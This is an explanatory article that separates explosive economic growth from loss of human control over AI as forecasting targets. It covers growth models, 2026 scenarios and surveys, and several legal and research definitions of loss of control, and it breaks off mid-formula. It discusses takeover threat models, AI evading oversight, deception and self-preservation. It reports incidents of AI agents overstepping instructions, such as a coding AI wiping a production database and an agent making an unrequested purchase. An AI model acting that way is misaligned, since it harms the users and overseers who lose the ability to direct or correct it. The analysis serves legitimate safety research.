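# Explosive economic growth and loss of human control as separate forecasting targets

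## How fast growth and loss of control came to be forecast as one event

Explosive economic growth and loss of human control are two possible consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. Explosive growth means that output grows about ten times faster than it does now, a rate most writers put at 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape important outcomes. Researchers and grant-makers have often discussed these different outcomes together as "transformative AI", and have often used a growth rate as a proxy for both.

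A forecasting target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about, stated so that someone could later tell whether it happened. "AI will change everything by 2040" is too vague, because two honest people could disagree in 2041 about whether it had happened. "World output will be at least 20 percent higher in 2040 than in 2039, after inflation" is specific enough. "Humanity will have lost control of AI by 2040" looks like a target, but it would have to be defined much more precisely before anyone could settle it.

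### What output figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. Economists adjust both for inflation so that rising prices alone do not count as growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that American data-centre construction, one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, had by itself raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the money buys imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP because it is produced abroad.

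World figures are based on data that countries supply, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) harmonises and supplements with its own projections. It revises these projections at each release, sometimes substantially, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. The IMF's October 2026 forecast put world growth for the year at 3.1 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

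Writers on AI tend to convert annual growth rates into doubling times, because growth compounds and annual percentages are a poor guide to its scale. Output growing at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Growth of 3 percent a year doubles output in about 23 years, 15 percent in 5, and 30 percent in 2.6. In the 23 years that one doubling takes at 3 percent, growth of 30 percent would multiply output more than 400 times.

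Economic output reflects how much a technology is used, and use can lag far behind capabilities (what AI systems are able to do). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe rapid progress in AI models, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far. Regulation could prolong the gap. A short forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, describes a scenario in which governments keep strong AI from changing housing or medicine, so GDP barely changes despite very capable systems.

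### How "transformative" became a growth rate

The term "transformative AI" originally had no numerical threshold. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined it as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote the post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He listed several ways AI could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some epochal technology, or perform most of the world's full-time jobs at a cost similar to human workers'. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI could also drive the transition directly, which would not necessarily involve economic growth. For example, a state that used AI to watch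 everyone could permanently change civilisation while its output grew at only 2 percent a year.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people misunderstood the definition, usually by imagining something much too small. To show the scale he meant, he used a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from the same period, described the term "transformative AI" as "poorly defined and often used ambiguously".

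Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition of transformative AI for a long report on when it might arrive. Cotra based the definition on the industrial revolution, during which world growth rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI was software that causes a "tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. With the economy growing at 2 to 3 percent a year, that means growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

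Cotra's interview with AXRP is also the clearest record of the motive. She said Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk from transformative AI, and had designed the term to cover whatever might prove "really intensely good or intensely bad" about AI progress, without arguing over whether the machine would be a single program or have feelings. The definition therefore deliberately included both good and bad futures. Defining the term by economic growth was one step away from the original concern about catastrophe, and Cotra's forecast took another. Her model estimated when the computation needed to train one transformative model would become affordable, and used that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI.

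Because of the proviso about profitable use, Cotra's definition describes a capability, which software could have without being used. The proviso is easily lost in retelling. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), another Open Philanthropy report, describes Cotra's transformative AI (TAI) as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year, which reads as a claim about what the economy will do. Davidson set out to check Cotra's estimates, roughly a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, against economics. Davidson argued that strong reasons to expect 3 percent growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth "and so rule out TAI being developed this century".

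Davidson found no such reasons and judged explosive growth plausible. Open Philanthropy used its timeline for transformative AI to decide how much priority to give several causes, including AI risk. Under the growth-based definition, an economist's argument against fast growth could therefore count as an argument against urgency about AI risk. This would not have followed from Karnofsky's definition, under which AI could also be transformative through surveillance and weapons.

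### Takeoff speed as a matter of output

The meaning of "takeoff" changed in a similar way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, describes it as the transition from AI having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. Influence is closely related to control. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The start and end points remained vague.

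In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses only world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, close to the bottom of Cotra's range, and the one-year doubling requires 100 percent. The test sets no date for either. In a slow takeoff, people live for a while in an economy that AI has visibly transformed before the most powerful systems arrive. Otherwise, those systems arrive while the world still looks ordinary. Christiano considered output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

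That made the test attractive to people who mainly wanted to know how much warning they would get. A forum essay, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, observes that people generally treat slow takeoff as safer. The essay finds that it probably is safer on the whole, but far from unambiguously so. In ordinary discussion, though, a forecast about the order of two doublings could be mistaken for a forecast about danger. Takeoff could also be defined by capability. In a later report, Davidson measured it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

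Growth was an appealing target because statistical agencies already measure it and publish the figures. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects that people may lose control before growth picks up, but also sets out the opposing case that world output is "concrete and easy to measure".

Kokotajlo was arguing against an established habit, and describes Cotra's definition as apparently the standard one and Christiano's test as widely adopted. The two meanings have appeared together since. In 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that the most straightforward way of building such AI would probably end with AI taking over. Her definition no longer included a growth rate and instead referred to an explosion in science and technology leading to a "qualitatively different future". The economist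 Jakub Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes the subject as the study of huge growth potential but also of AI takeover and even human extinction. Others use "transformative" in a purely economic sense. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, say that AI has "transformative effects" in a scenario where US growth reaches 15 percent a year, which is below Cotra's threshold.

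A merged target is a single question, definition or indicator that both explosive growth and loss of control can satisfy or move. Cotra's definition was designed to be one, and Christiano's test became one as people used it.

### Four possible outcomes

Taking the two questions separately gives four combinations.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **No fast growth** | AI spreads through offices as earlier software did, output grows about 3 percent a year, and people can still withdraw or retrain the systems. | An AI too expensive for ordinary business gains a decisive hold over a government while the economy carries on as before. |
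| **Fast growth** | AI and robots double output every year or two, within limits that governments set and can enforce. | AI-run factories and laboratories double output every year or two, and nobody is able to stop or redirect them. |

The top left cell is roughly the world of 2026. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the fullest picture of fast growth without loss of control, in a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to halt AI development for some years once AI is about as capable as top human experts. GDP growth still reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, enough to double the economy in little more than a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Kokotajlo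 credits the halt with keeping the loss of control "at bay", though he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments follow the plan.

People find the top right cell hardest to picture. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is too expensive to replace many workers, so it adds little to output. But it is clever enough to persuade a government that the existing safeguards are adequate, and by the time it becomes cheap, it is too late to correct it.

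In that story, growth eventually accelerates, so the same history belongs in the top right cell in one decade and the bottom right cell in the next. The table therefore needs a date. It also treats growth and loss of control as yes-or-no questions, though both are matters of degree. An economy can grow at 12 percent, and people can lose control of some systems and keep it over others.

### Three senses of "independent"

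Someone who calls explosive growth and loss of control independent may mean any of three things.

All four combinations of explosive growth and loss of control, with each either occurring or not, are logically possible because neither outcome includes the other by definition. This is a weak claim, since it would hold even if three of the combinations had substantial probability and the fourth had almost none.

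Explosive growth and loss of control by some fixed date are statistically independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives growth a 30 percent chance and loss of control 20 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 6 percent. If the forecaster instead puts the chance of both at 15 percent, loss of control has a 50 percent chance in worlds with explosive growth and only about 7 percent in worlds without it. All four combinations of outcomes still have some probability, so the two remain logically independent despite the strong statistical link.

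The two outcomes are causally independent if neither brings about or prevents the other. They can still be correlated, because a common cause may make both more likely. Kokotajlo treats them as separate effects of advances in AI capabilities, each with its own delay. Outcomes that do affect each other can also be uncorrelated. For example, rapid growth might lead companies to hand decisions to AI too quickly but also fund better safeguards, and the two effects could cancel out.

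In a conversation published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, Ajeya Cotra saw a "very strong correlation" between how much people expect AI to speed up science and industry and how much they fear it will go badly. The host, Rob Wiblin, described expectations ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to more than 1,000 percent a year, which is wide enough for such a correlation to appear. But this is one observer's impression of people's opinions, and it does not establish that the outcomes themselves are linked. People might hold these opinions because the two outcomes really do tend to arrive together, or because they are used to picturing both at once.

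## What counts as explosive economic growth

Forecasters define explosive growth differently. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require gross world product to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Their review of the arguments, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same 30 percent threshold that Davidson had used. Comparing with the previous peak excludes growth that is only recovery from a disaster.

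Other thresholds are lower, including Christiano's four-year doubling. The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, each with partners, chose 15 percent for a bet on US GDP per person. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. Moll and Imas (2026) argue about a still lower threshold, 10 percent, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

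| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 18.9% (four-year doubling) | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Moll and Imas recommend starting with a level of output and working back to the growth rate needed to reach it. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, and increasing it tenfold takes 16.6 percent. If household incomes kept pace with output, a family living on $80,000 today would have about $330,000 after 15 years of 10 percent growth, and about $4.1 million after 15 years of 30 percent growth.

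These levels assume that the growth rate lasts, but most of the thresholds require it for only one year. If output doubled once over two years, growing 41 percent each year, it would pass every annual threshold in the table, even if growth then returned permanently to 3 percent.

It also matters whose output the threshold refers to. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries that were catching up. Those countries could adopt existing technology from elsewhere. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares 15 percent growth to China's rise over a quarter of a century, though China's growth averaged closer to 10 percent. A small country can even report very high growth because of accounting, as Ireland did in 2015 when multinational companies moved assets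 there. No country at the technological frontier has sustained double-digit growth for 15 years.

### Labour that can be built

Growth models allow such rates once AI can do people's work. Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest version starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, because the same number of workers must run twice as many machines. The next doubling adds another 23 percent but requires twice as much new capital. A society can save more to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers, so growth from investment alone fades.

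AI that could replace a worker in any job would remove this limit, because firms could buy more of it. Labour and capital would then both grow through investment:

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ₁ × L

dK/dt = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ₂ × K

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, f is the fraction of that investment spent on AI workers, and c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. The last terms subtract what wears out. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines and AI workers the next year. Growth therefore settles at a constant rate, even if technology never improves. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the US economy, that rate exceeds 30 percent a year if c is at most $150,000 × s^(10/7).

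They estimate c at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and a best guess of the computation a human brain performs (10^15 operations a second). At that cost, saving 20 percent of output is enough, which is in line with historical saving rates in Western countries. The required saving rate is sensitive to the guess. By the same formula, an AI worker costing $50,000 would require saving 46 percent of output, and one costing $150,000 would require saving all of it.

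Automated research could make growth accelerate further. New ideas raise the output of every worker and machine, so an economy that doubles its inputs and also improves its technology more than doubles its output. Ideas get harder to find, but the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use still implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. If output rises in proportion to labour and capital, 1 percent more labour, capital and research effort then yields about 1.32 percent more output. The extra output funds more research, and the growth rate keeps rising. Output in such a model becomes infinite at a finite date, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth first.

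On Davidson's account, something like this loop operated for most of history, when more output fed more people, who had more ideas. It ended around 1900, when people in richer societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose. GDP per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2 percent a year. AI workers would restore the loop, because more output could again produce more workers and so more ideas.

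The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results follow trivially from removing human labour from the equation, and that they are fragile. If returns to the remaining inputs fall even slightly short of proportional, growth settles at an ordinary finite rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's algebra allows for a larger shortfall. With the research loop running, a 1 percent rise in inputs needs to produce only 0.68 percent more output directly for growth to keep accelerating. But that margin comes entirely from the 0.32 estimate, which researchers measured on human science.

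Factories take time to build, however much thinking AI can do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. It estimates that the economy could double in about a year, even with no improvement in technology, if production were concentrated in the industries most important for making more of the same equipment. Physical production alone does not seem to rule out the higher thresholds.

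### Bottlenecks

All of these calculations assume that AI can do essentially every job. If people still do some of the work, the outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace products from the slow-growing part of the economy with products from the fast-growing part. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1, the shares of spending stay fixed as prices change. When it is below 1, plenty of one kind of product cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

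Suppose that half of spending goes on products that AI automates, and that this half becomes *a* times as productive while the other half stays as it was. If workers and machines stay where they are, output is multiplied by

[½ × a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the square root of *a*, so a tenfold gain raises output 3.2-fold. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 1 / (½ × 1/a + ½), and the same gain raises output only 1.8-fold. Even infinite productivity in the automated half would then only double output, because the other half still produces what it did before.

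When σ is 0.5, the automated half's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent after the tenfold gain, because its products become cheap and plentiful. As automation succeeds, further progress in that half adds less to output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and showed that growth can stay steady even with nearly complete automation. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, if some step still needs people.

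Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the point with a hypothetical in which AI makes all software free. By the formula above, if a product accounts for 2 percent of spending, making it free would raise output by about 2 percent, no matter how remarkable the technology is.

The example is a little too pessimistic because it assumes that workers and machines can't move into the slow half. If they could move freely, the tenfold gain would raise output 2.3-fold, and even an unlimited gain would raise it at most fourfold. Fourfold growth over 15 years is 9.7 percent a year, so an economy that could never automate half of its spending would just miss even the 10 percent threshold over that period. Under the same assumptions, sustaining 15 percent growth for 15 years would require automating at least 65 percent of spending, and sustaining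 30 percent would require at least 86 percent. These figures leave out ordinary productivity growth and extra capital, both of which would raise output further.

A short burst of explosive growth requires much less automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation of AI investment and automation produces growth above 20 percent a year once AI does only about 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result surprised Epoch's researchers. It is compatible with the bottleneck arithmetic, because automating 30 percent of spending in the simple example could at most double output, which is enough for about four years of 20 percent growth. The burst continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks before the gains from the old ones run out.

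### Scenarios and forecasts from 2026

The Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes these bottlenecks by treating the US economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it cuts costs, and how much of the work it does alone. Each scenario also specifies how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment up to the start of 2030.

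| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario comes near any of the thresholds. Its growth of 15.4 on the paper's logarithmic scale equals 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, which passes the 15 percent threshold but is well short of 30 percent. To reach that rate, AI must more than double productivity on the tasks it affects, do 90 percent of that work without a person, and create no new tasks for people. The paper's estimates for mid-2026 imply that AI performs about 1.4 percent of the economy's work, and that share would have to rise roughly twentyfold in three and a half years.

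The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. They leave out robotics, since AI affects only cognitive work in the model, and the feedback loop from AI research to better AI. Either could raise growth. Even in the extreme scenario, faster discovery of ideas adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical work and ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues use the same estimate of how hard ideas are to find as Erdil and Besiroglu do, and they say their research effect is probably a lower bound.

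In August 2026 they also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, and fed the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario.

In surveys, experts have forecast slower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow about 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above official and private projections of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

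Respondents also gave forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching them on cost and reliability. In that scenario, the experts expected growth of around 4 percent a year. Economists alone forecast 3.5 percent, looking ahead to 2050.

This result is striking because AI in the rapid scenario can do more than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where it affects no physical work. Some of the gap arises because Karger and colleagues described only what AI could do and reminded respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use, whereas the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario specifies heavy use. But the respondents also disagreed among themselves, mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists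 and economists agree on AI?* (2026) also reports that economists and AI insiders still disagreed widely, even with an incentive to find common ground.

Earlier models that assume full automation give much higher figures. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham's collection of such estimates, includes a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which automating all work within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. If automation takes five years instead, growth reaches nearly the same pace much sooner, with output doubling every four years.

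Jones (2026), a co-author of the Anthropic Institute paper, takes an intermediate position in an article translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. Jones expects that tasks still requiring people will hold back growth for a long time, but thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year once AI has automated almost all of them. That would be far above the 2 percent average growth in US GDP per person over 150 years, but not explosive by any threshold here.

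### Five assumptions under test

Moll and Imas accept the theory behind explosive growth. They say that a standard textbook model will produce it with innocuous-looking numbers, and that AI capabilities are already exploding. But they consider 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. The two forecasts could both be right because they cover different periods.

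According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth soon would require all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The fifth assumption is the weakest part of their argument. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with constant technology, growth exceeds 30 percent a year solely because the number of AI workers increases, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* also assumes no technical progress beyond automation. Faster research might still be necessary to build robots good enough for physical work, but it would then be a way to meet the first assumption rather than a separate requirement.

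The claim that automation will be fast is harder to defend. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation could hold AI back only through lasting, worldwide coordination, given the profits at stake and the falling cost of training AI. This is a good reply to someone who thinks governments will prevent explosive growth all century, but a weaker one to Moll and Imas, because ordinary licensing rules, liability and slow construction could delay automation by 15 years without any coordination.

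The second assumption restates the bottleneck problem. Erdil and Besiroglu fairly complain that many critics name a bottleneck without saying how much growth it would still allow. They also doubt that a preference for human-made goods and services would matter much once AI could flexibly replace people. The arithmetic above partly supports both sides. When the elasticity is 0.5, a bottleneck that covers half of spending rules out long-lasting explosive growth, while one that covers a tenth does not. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, and published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1.

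Demand could keep up with explosive growth even if workers' total income did not rise. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, so workers as a group could not buy the extra output from their wages. Owners of capital could, and they could also spend their gains on more machines, which count towards GDP just as consumer goods do. Erdil and Besiroglu note that savings might rise if wealth went to people who save a lot, but might fall if people spent their expected wealth early. Firms would still need to believe that someone would eventually want what the machines make. The Bennett School's article notes that few economic studies of AI consider what the higher productivity will be for.

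Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is the only one about AI doing harm. Erdil and Besiroglu include alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, among nine possible obstacles to explosive growth. Both arguments include unsafe AI because it could slow the economy down.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether automation will be fast and whether spending on its products will continue. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against high confidence, partly because they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

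### What GDP leaves out

Explosive growth as defined here is growth in measured output, and AI could change life a great deal without changing that measure. GDP values most products at the price people pay. If someone replaces a paid accountant with a free AI assistant that gives equally good advice, measured output can fall. Korinek and colleagues leave the value of AI used at home out of their model because it lies largely outside GDP.

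GDP can also understate the value of new goods. A drug that cures a previously fatal disease enters GDP at its sale price, which may be a small fraction of what patients would have paid for it. Erdil and Besiroglu deal with this by specifying that statistical agencies must measure output, including new kinds of product, at least as well as they do in today's leading economies. That makes the target depend on the quality of the statistics as well as on the economy.

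The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a current expense, even though it is an investment in something they will keep using. Meanwhile, the huge spending on equipment counts toward GDP immediately. GDP can therefore overstate what AI contributes now and understate the wider productivity gains that follow.

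GDP is least informative about technology that its owner does not sell. If a laboratory keeps its best model for its own use, the national accounts record the chips, electricity and salaries, but not what the model could do for a customer. They also value most military services at cost, so a cheap AI system that could disable another country's defences would add little to GDP.

### Control in the growth models

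None of these models has a variable for who is in control. Korinek and colleagues say they omit catastrophic risks and political economy, either of which could matter in any of their scenarios. Karger and colleagues' economic forecasts cover growth, productivity, employment and the distribution of wealth. Jones discusses catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, separately from the growth model.

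Some researchers assume in their growth forecasts that people have solved the problems of AI safety and alignment. RAND, an American research organisation, makes this assumption in its scenario with AI agents. Using a growth model, it estimates that embracing agents would add 3.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2025 and 2045, compared with limiting AI to tools.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equations include decisions about what share of output the economy invests and what fraction of that investment goes into AI workers. The model would give the same growth rate for the same two numbers whether an elected government, a handful of shareholders or the AI systems themselves chose them.

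## What counts as loss of human control

If AI systems chose how much an economy invests and nobody could overrule them, most people would call that a loss of control, however fast or slowly the economy grew. Experts disagree about less obvious cases. One AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date" in an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources. The study notes that a chatbot that bypasses a single guardrail has technically caused a loss of control.

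People have not yet agreed on a scale for measuring loss of control, whereas disputes about explosive growth are mostly about where to set the threshold on an agreed scale. Some definitions of loss of control depend on whether people can recover, others on how much damage an incident does, and others on whether an AI system followed its instructions.

### Five definitions compared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, defines loss of control as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems act "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". In a report for the AI safety lab Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noted that this left it unclear whether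 a scenario counted if people could recover with great difficulty. The new wording includes that scenario. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even an irrecoverable loss need not end in extinction, because humanity could survive indefinitely with no real influence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, keeps the older phrase about having no clear path back. Its 2025 version mentioned "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people), but the 2026 version refers only to advanced systems. It also covers more routes to loss of control than the other definitions. AI systems might undermine control measures, but people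 might also cede control passively, release highly autonomous systems on purpose, or lose influence through gradual changes in the economy, culture and government.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). It lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The Code does not require the loss to be hard to reverse.

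What the Code's wording covers depends heavily on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues describe a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after users had told it not to change anything. Those users could not reliably direct it, so the incident fits the Code's literal wording. But Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant to include such incidents, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

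*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the largest AI models, refers to loss of control without defining it. Under one clause, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Another clause requires developers to report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Both clauses apply even if the developer later regains control.

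The broadest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It counts any of seven kinds of behaviour as a loss-of-control scenario, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown. Only the seventh, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm, so a literal reading would include an assistant that writes 250 words when its user asked for 200.

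The U.S. Congress bill also groups loss-of-control scenarios with other "adverse AI incidents", including a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. A yearly count of adverse incidents would therefore combine loss of control with economic harm. It could rise because AI was displacing workers, even if every system followed its owner's instructions.

| Definition | Whose control? | Must it be hard to reverse? | Does any departure from instructions count? |
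|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans' | No | Perhaps, if read literally |
| *Singapore Consensus* 2026 | Humans' | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's or user's | No | No, there must also be serious harm or a risk of it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The designers' or operators' | No | Yes |

A definition that counts every departure from instructions as loss of control would include cases of good judgement, which is a deeper problem than including trivial cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally, which is unsafe because it can produce results nobody wanted. Under implicit control,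 it interprets orders with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what people probably meant. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders. A useful assistant needs some freedom to depart from the literal words, but each step in that direction makes it harder to predict.

None of the five definitions requires AI that surpasses people. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of their capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does expect that AI would need much greater capabilities than it had in early 2026 to cause loss of control, including the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block attempts to regain control. Stix and colleagues found other writers who associate loss of control with AI more intelligent than humans, or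 with superintelligence. Requiring superhuman AI by definition would make it harder for forecasters to tell how closely loss of control and explosive growth are linked. Loss of control then couldn't happen before a milestone that would probably also speed up growth, so the two would look connected whatever the evidence.

### Active and passive loss

Loss of control can be active, when AI systems work against human oversight, or passive, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee or reverse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this distinction, but its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

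Uuk and colleagues narrow the subject further. They define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and they study only cases in which the AI seeks power without anyone intending it. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that such an AI might need, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use that phrase to rate the quality of the evidence and warn against reading it as a probability. Their judgment does not cover passive loss. For example, an AI system that never deceived anyone or resisted shutdown could still end up making decisions that no person was able to check.

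### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify what counts as loss of control by sorting it into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions. They then placed scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, both by stopping the AI and by interrupting whatever it has set in motion.

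This produced three categories:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. An example is OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

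Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the second and third. This seems right for ordinary use, since otherwise the term would cover any software agent that made a minor mistake, such as buying the wrong item.

To place scenarios on the axes, they needed numbers, and they used economic damage. The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks on data that count as national-level events, adjusted for inflation. The top of the scale is $550 trillion. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on the logarithm of the damage:

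score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

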